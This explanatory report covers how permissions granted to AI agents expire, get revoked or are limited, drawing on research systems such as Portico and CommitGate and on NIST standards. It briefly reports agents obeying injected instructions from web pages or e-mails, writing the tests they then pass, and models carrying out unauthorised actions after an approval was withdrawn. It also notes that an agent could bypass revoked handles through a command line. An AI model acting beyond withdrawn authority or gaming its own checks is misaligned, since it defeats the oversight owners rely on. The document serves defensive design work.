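If saved approvals expired, the agent would have to ask again, which could either restore people's attention or reduce it further. Research on recurring prompts in operating systems gives reason for pessimism, as does the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch an unneeded rule at each renewal as often as the testers caught a dangerous command. By the formula for extra life, monthly renewals with a 17% detection rate would leave an unneeded rule in force for about 164 days. If fortnightly renewals tired people and the rate fell to 5%, the rule would last 273 days. Weekly renewals at 5% would leave it in force for 137 days, about 27 days less than monthly renewals at 17%, but would require more than four times as many prompts.

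But renewals need not add many prompts. A developer with 20 saved rules would get 20 extra prompts a day if the rules expired daily, but fewer than one if they expired monthly. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, so one more would add little to their fatigue, though they might easily miss it. In auto mode, where few other prompts remain, the same request would stand out.

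The content of an approval prompt may matter more than how often it appears. Developers say they pay more attention to unexpected requests, and they reject plans 13 times as often as single commands. Asking whether an agent should still be able to run any Python program, three months after the project that required it, is closer to asking for approval of a plan than of a command. That question might therefore get a better answer than a request to approve a single command, but no published test has compared the two.

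Renewals also give people more than one chance to catch a mistake. If a developer wrongly renews a rule, nothing may go wrong for weeks, and the rule can be removed at the next renewal, whereas wrongly approving a command that deletes a database does the damage immediately. A catch rate of 13.6% is very poor for the final check before a deletion, but over repeated renewals it would eventually clear out unneeded rules.

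Agent makers could settle much of this from their own records. They know when each user saved a rule, and their software could log when an agent last used it. They have published how often people approve requests, but not how long saved rules stay in force after their last use or how many users ever delete one. A company could also let rules expire after a day for some users, after a month for others and never for the rest, then insert one harmless imitation of a dangerous request into each group's work, as Anthropic did with its testers. That would measure how the extra prompts affect attention. The evidence on this so far comes from a single company's trial with invented tasks and from developers' own descriptions of how they respond to prompts.

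## Expiry rules for AI agent permissions

Software makers could easily add an expiry time to the approvals that coding agents save. Choosing that time is harder, because a period that suits a person can be far too long for an agent. Suppose an office worker has permission to change customer records for one hour and makes a change every five minutes, or 12 in total. An agent that makes ten changes a minute would make 600 in the same hour. To limit the agent to 12 changes, the permission would have to expire after 72 seconds.

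### What an hour allows

The extra changes raise the risk of damage from the agent's own actions. If each change has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious damage, the worker has about a 1.2% chance of causing some within the hour, and the agent has about 45%. For theft, how long the credential stays valid matters more, because a thief can steal an idle agent's credential as easily as a busy one's. An agent's exposure therefore depends on its number of actions as well as on time, but the formula for extra life accounts only for time.

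Time limits also don't adjust to how long the work takes. A program proves that it has permission by sending a token, a string of characters, with each request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it.

Suppose an agent's tasks take 20 minutes on average, and a running task has the same chance of finishing in each minute, however long it has already run. With a one-hour term, about 5% of tasks lose their permission before they finish. The rest finish early, and across all tasks the permission stays open for an average of 41 minutes after the work is done, long enough for 410 more actions at 10 a minute. A 20-minute term cuts the leftover time to about seven minutes but interrupts 37% of tasks. Interruptions can also do damage, since an agent that loses access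 while moving customer records may leave them split between two systems.

The usual remedy is to renew the token during the task. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a sign-in standards body, recommends renewal methods that don't give the agent more access than it needs. But if the software renews every token automatically until the agent stops, the expiry time no longer limits the task, only how long a stolen token works.

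### Ending a permission on a date

A date is still the simplest trigger for expiry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which every permission has a built-in expiry time. An agent that needs access for months gets it through a series of short renewals, and the system records each one. As with temporary administrator rights, short terms limit the access available to an attacker who takes over an agent.

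*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two levels of expiry for agents that work on a schedule. For example, the owner of an agent that compiles a nightly sales report signs a long-lived delegation that names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and a fixed end date. The agent can't open the sales database with this delegation. Each night, the software uses it to create a short-lived permission for that run. If the delegation lasts 90 days and each run gets 20 minutes, the agent has access for 30 of 2,160 hours, or 1.4% of the time.

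This reduces exposure, but nobody reviews the nightly permissions, and the owner reconsiders the agent only on day 90. If the last person who read the report leaves the company on day 5, the agent will still open the database on 85 more nights. A thief who can make the software issue nightly permissions can also keep getting them until day 90.

### Ending a permission with the task

Event-based expiry avoids having to guess how long a task will take. Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws a coding agent's extra permissions once the agent has finished the part of the job that needed them. In the main example, an agent adding a timeout to a program starts in `src/api.py` and has to continue the change in `src/serialization.py`.

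A written contract lists the files the agent can use from the start, the ones it can ask for and the events that end the extra access. The task then runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. Portico refuses, because the contract forbids them.
3. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this on request, so Portico issues temporary handles, which are references that let the agent read and edit that file.
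4. The agent makes the change and the test passes. Portico cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries an old handle again, and Portico refuses.

Portico relies on events that the agent can't fake in a message, such as a person's decision or the result of a test that Portico itself launched, so the agent can't keep its access by claiming that the work is unfinished.

To measure the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In another six cases, whether the agent could make a forbidden change to a file depended only on whether an old permission still applied. Portico blocked all six changes, and the other version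 allowed them all.

These results confirm that Portico works as designed. They don't estimate how often agents misuse leftover access, because a system that never withdraws permissions will always let agents reuse them. Santos-Grueiro describes the six-case comparison as a check that the mechanism follows its rules.

Withdrawing access also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In coding tasks that often needed extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In trials on real open-source projects, they completed 31 of 42 with Portico and all 42 when nothing was withdrawn. Some contracts ended access too early, some gave the agent no way to regain it, and some agents failed to ask again. A company might accept fewer completed tasks where agents can access its payment system, but many developers would probably switch Portico off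 for everyday work. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long people take to write the contracts.

Permissions that expire when a task is finished work best for tasks with a clear end, such as a passing test. An agent that manages somebody's calendar never finishes its task, so its permission also needs an expiry date.

### Ending a permission when something changes

A permission can go out of date while the task is still running. Suppose a user lets an agent investigate a failing test. The agent saves text from a tool as a rule for its future work, replaces the test with one that contacts an outside server, and hands the program's release to another agent. The user had approved only the first agent's investigation of the test.

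Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, proposed a way to handle such changes in July 2026. The user fixes a ceiling, which is everything the agent could ever do under this permission, and a list of the changes that the permission can survive. Software outside the agent's control enforces both. At any moment,

permissions in force = permissions proposed ∩ ceiling,

where ∩ means the overlap between the two. Below the ceiling, the software can take permissions away freely, but it can add them only when the agent meets conditions that the user set in advance.

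For example, the ceiling might let an agent edit a shop's website and publish it to a private test site. At first the agent can only edit, and it can publish to the test site once its work passes a review. It can't publish to the live site without a new permission from the user, no matter how many reviews it passes.

Zhang and Zhang set a fixed ceiling because an agent often produces the evidence in its own favour, for example by writing the tests that it then passes. Even an accurate record of success shows only that the agent is competent, and a competent agent may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The ceiling also limits risk drift, the process by which safe shuttle flights led NASA to accept more damage, because a run of successes can't expand the agent's permissions. Drift could still return at renewal if a user pleased with the record sets a higher ceiling each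 time.

Suspension is a separate safeguard. If something changes that isn't on the user's list, the software suspends the permission before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang group the changes to watch for into six classes:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| How the agent makes decisions | Somebody replaces its language model, or it saves a new instruction |
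| What the agent can reach | It gains a new tool or access to the internet |
| Who does the work | It hands part of the task to another agent |
| The stage of the task | It moves from testing a program to publishing it |
| Which content influences it | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction |
| The safeguards around it | Somebody loosens an approval rule or switches off a log |

A change in the stage of the task is the easiest to miss. When an agent moves from testing to publishing, its model, tools and instructions may stay the same, so comparing the software before and after would show no difference.

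Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its actions above the ceiling if the enforcing software checks every protected action and correctly judges what each one can do. They have not measured how often permissions go out of date in practice or how many harmless changes would trigger a suspension. The second number could be large, since an agent that saves 20 notes a day would be suspended 20 times a day if the user had left note-taking off the list. Choosing the ceiling is also difficult, because lowering it increases protection but interrupts more useful work.

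*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies a similar idea to share trading. An agent may have passed its safety tests on the assumption that markets would be calm. If a severe disruption makes that evidence irrelevant, the system can lower the agent's trading limit or require a person to approve each trade, even though the agent hasn't changed. Every change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still queued when the limit falls and version 42 begins, the system refuses it. Shajari tested this with scripted cases and a simulated broker, so the results don't show how it would perform in a real market or in other kinds of work.

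Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three AI agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed valid after a fact it depended on had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, so no expiry rule would have helped.

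### Ending a permission after a number of uses

Zhang and Zhang's model also limits each permission with a budget of protected actions instead of a deadline. A budget of 50 changes to customer records sets the same limit for a fast agent as for a slow one. An agent making ten changes a minute would use it up in five minutes, and an agent making one an hour would take about two days.

A budget of 50 changes also needs an expiry date, because an agent that stops after 49 could otherwise keep the last one forever. The budget should count files rather than commands, because a single command can delete 10,000 files. For payments, the budget should be a sum of money.

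Limits on individual agents can still allow many changes in total. Fifty agents limited to 50 changes each can together change 2,500 records. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

The evidence for these proposals varies a great deal:

| Proposal | What it controls | Evidence |
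|---|---|---|
| Portico, by Santos-Grueiro | Access after part of a task ends | Controlled coding tasks and small trials on real projects |
| The ceiling, by Zhang and Zhang | Changes in the agent or its setting, and number of uses | Mathematical proof, no measurements |
| Version numbers, by Shajari | Orders approved under earlier conditions | Scripted tests in simulated trading |

### Permissions passed to other agents

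An agent often delegates part of its work to sub-agents and has to pass on some of its permissions. If each sub-agent gets a fresh term, access can continue well past the original deadline. Suppose a user gives an agent one hour of access. After 59 minutes, the agent creates a sub-agent with its own hour, and 59 minutes later that sub-agent creates another with the same term. The user's one-hour permission now lasts 178 minutes, and further sub-agents can extend it again.

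The five-plane design prevents this by letting delegation shorten a permission's life but never extend it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes depth-limited delegation, which caps the number of times agents can pass a permission on. If every agent creates five others, one round of delegation results in six agents and two rounds result in 31, which could take 310 actions a minute between them. South warned in 2025 that these chains lacked clear ways to narrow what each agent may do as permissions pass down them.

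A permission is harder to withdraw once an agent has passed it on. Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a conference, and that agent delegates the flights to a booking agent that also works for another department. The booking agent reserves ten seats and instructs the airline to complete the purchase at 5 p.m. At 3 p.m. the manager cancels the task. The first agent confirms the cancellation, the company revokes that agent's token, and its program stops. At 5 p.m. the airline completes the purchase anyway, because it had already accepted the instruction.

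*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to show why none of these three steps is enough. Shutting down the booking agent would stop the other department's legitimate work, but leaving it running would let it keep acting on the manager's withdrawn permission.

The solution first stops the system from issuing anything new under the withdrawn permission. Each outside service then blocks later actions that depend on that permission and reports what it had already accepted. The system also accounts for messages in transit, because two services can each report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. The booking agent can continue any work that the other department's permission alone covers.

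There are three possible results: the permission has no remaining effect, it still has some effect, or its remaining effect is unknown. If the airline doesn't respond, the result is unknown, however long the company waits. This rule is sensible because a timeout would otherwise look like a successful shutdown.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on a small set of scripted cases, and all 17 gave the expected result. A scheduled action still went through after the withdrawal in the three runs without a block at the receiving service, but not in the two runs with one. The tests did not involve real outside companies, and persuading an airline to install such a block may be harder than designing one.

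### Actions already under way

A permission can also end between an agent's last check and its action. In an example from Santos-Grueiro's study of advisories, an agent prepares a new version of a program for release, and then somebody revokes its only approval. The release service confirms that the program hasn't changed and releases it.

Checking an approval at the moment the action takes effect leaves no gap in which the approval could become invalid. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, does this with a single-use permission for one exact action. The service that carries out the action uses up the permission in the same step. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

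The check also has to confirm that the same approval is both live and for the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a customer's support ticket, and approval 4 covers version 8. Somebody revokes approval 4 after the ticket has moved to version 8. A check that tests the two conditions separately could find that approval 3 is live and version 8 is current, and allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

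Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a withdrawn approval by themselves, using five language models whose instructions included the rule about approvals. When an approval changed without notice, all five usually finished the task with unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for three of the models and a smaller share for the other two.

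In a further test, three models fixed bugs in programs and then published the results. When approval for a release to the live system had been withdrawn, an ordinary publishing service still accepted all 12 releases, while the protected service accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published instead to a test system, which their instructions named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use. Withdrawing a permission is less disruptive when the agent has an approved alternative.

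### Standards and company practice

American officials have begun to write standards for agents' credentials. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft plan for a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. They asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, and whether to tie an agent's identity to a particular task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

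The project's main result so far is a set of ten principles, published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for agents that can be traced to whoever launched them. Organisations should apply the principles according to the risk of the agent's work. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations and a practical guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis, so the details may still change.

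Companies already have some of the tools they need to limit agents' permissions. Cloud services issue credentials that last as little as 15 minutes, and South notes that companies can use their existing staff sign-in systems to manage agents' accounts centrally. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), two of the leading standards for connecting agents to outside services cover sign-in and broad categories of permission, while research systems control access more precisely by tying permissions to individual operations. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated and let the person contest them later.

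Nobody can sensibly renew a permission without knowing whose it is, and identifying the owner is a particular weakness with AI agents. South describes agents that act under a user's own identity, so a service can't tell whether the user or the agent made a request. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software, also supported a registration method that let any program sign itself up, which created large numbers of anonymous clients.

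*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes signed credentials that name both the agent and the person responsible for it. The permission runs for a set period, and the owner can end it early. Software normally has no leaving date, but a company could make an agent's permissions lapse when its owner leaves, unless somebody else takes over. In the earlier calculation with yearly reviews, removing access at departure cut the time an unneeded permission lasted by about four fifths.

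### What expiry can't prevent

Expiry does not prevent misuse while a credential is valid, and an agent can do more in that time than a person can. An agent that takes ten actions a minute can take 150 before a 15-minute credential expires. If a malicious e-mail tricks the agent into forwarding the owner's whole mailbox, that takes only one action, so cutting the term to five minutes would not prevent it. The company would have to stop the agent from sending mail to strangers, or have a person or program check each message before it goes out.

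Expiry also doesn't erase what an agent has already read, so a password may remain in its working memory after it loses access to the file. Santos-Grueiro's Portico is designed to withdraw an agent's ability to act, but it leaves the agent's memory unchanged. Somebody has to change the password once the agent no longer needs it.

All these schemes also depend on the agent having no other way to get the same result. Portico can cancel the handle for a file, but an agent with an unrestricted command line might still open the file with an ordinary command. The records would then show the permission as expired while the agent still had access.

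Shorter terms can overwhelm the people who renew permissions. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. If a company has 500 agents with ten permissions each, all on 30-day terms, someone has to make 5,000 decisions a month. That is about 250 per working day, or more than four hours of work at a minute each. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands once they had answered 50 prompts, and a reviewer at this company would reach that number within the first hour.

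Software could make most of these decisions by checking whether a test has passed, whether the agent has a new model or tool, and how many uses are left. Owners would then only have to decide every few months whether each agent should still be doing its job. If 100 people own the 500 agents, each person has five decisions per quarter, few enough to review what each agent did and which permissions it never used. If an owner missed the date, the agent would stop, so an agent that runs the payroll needs a second named person who can renew it.
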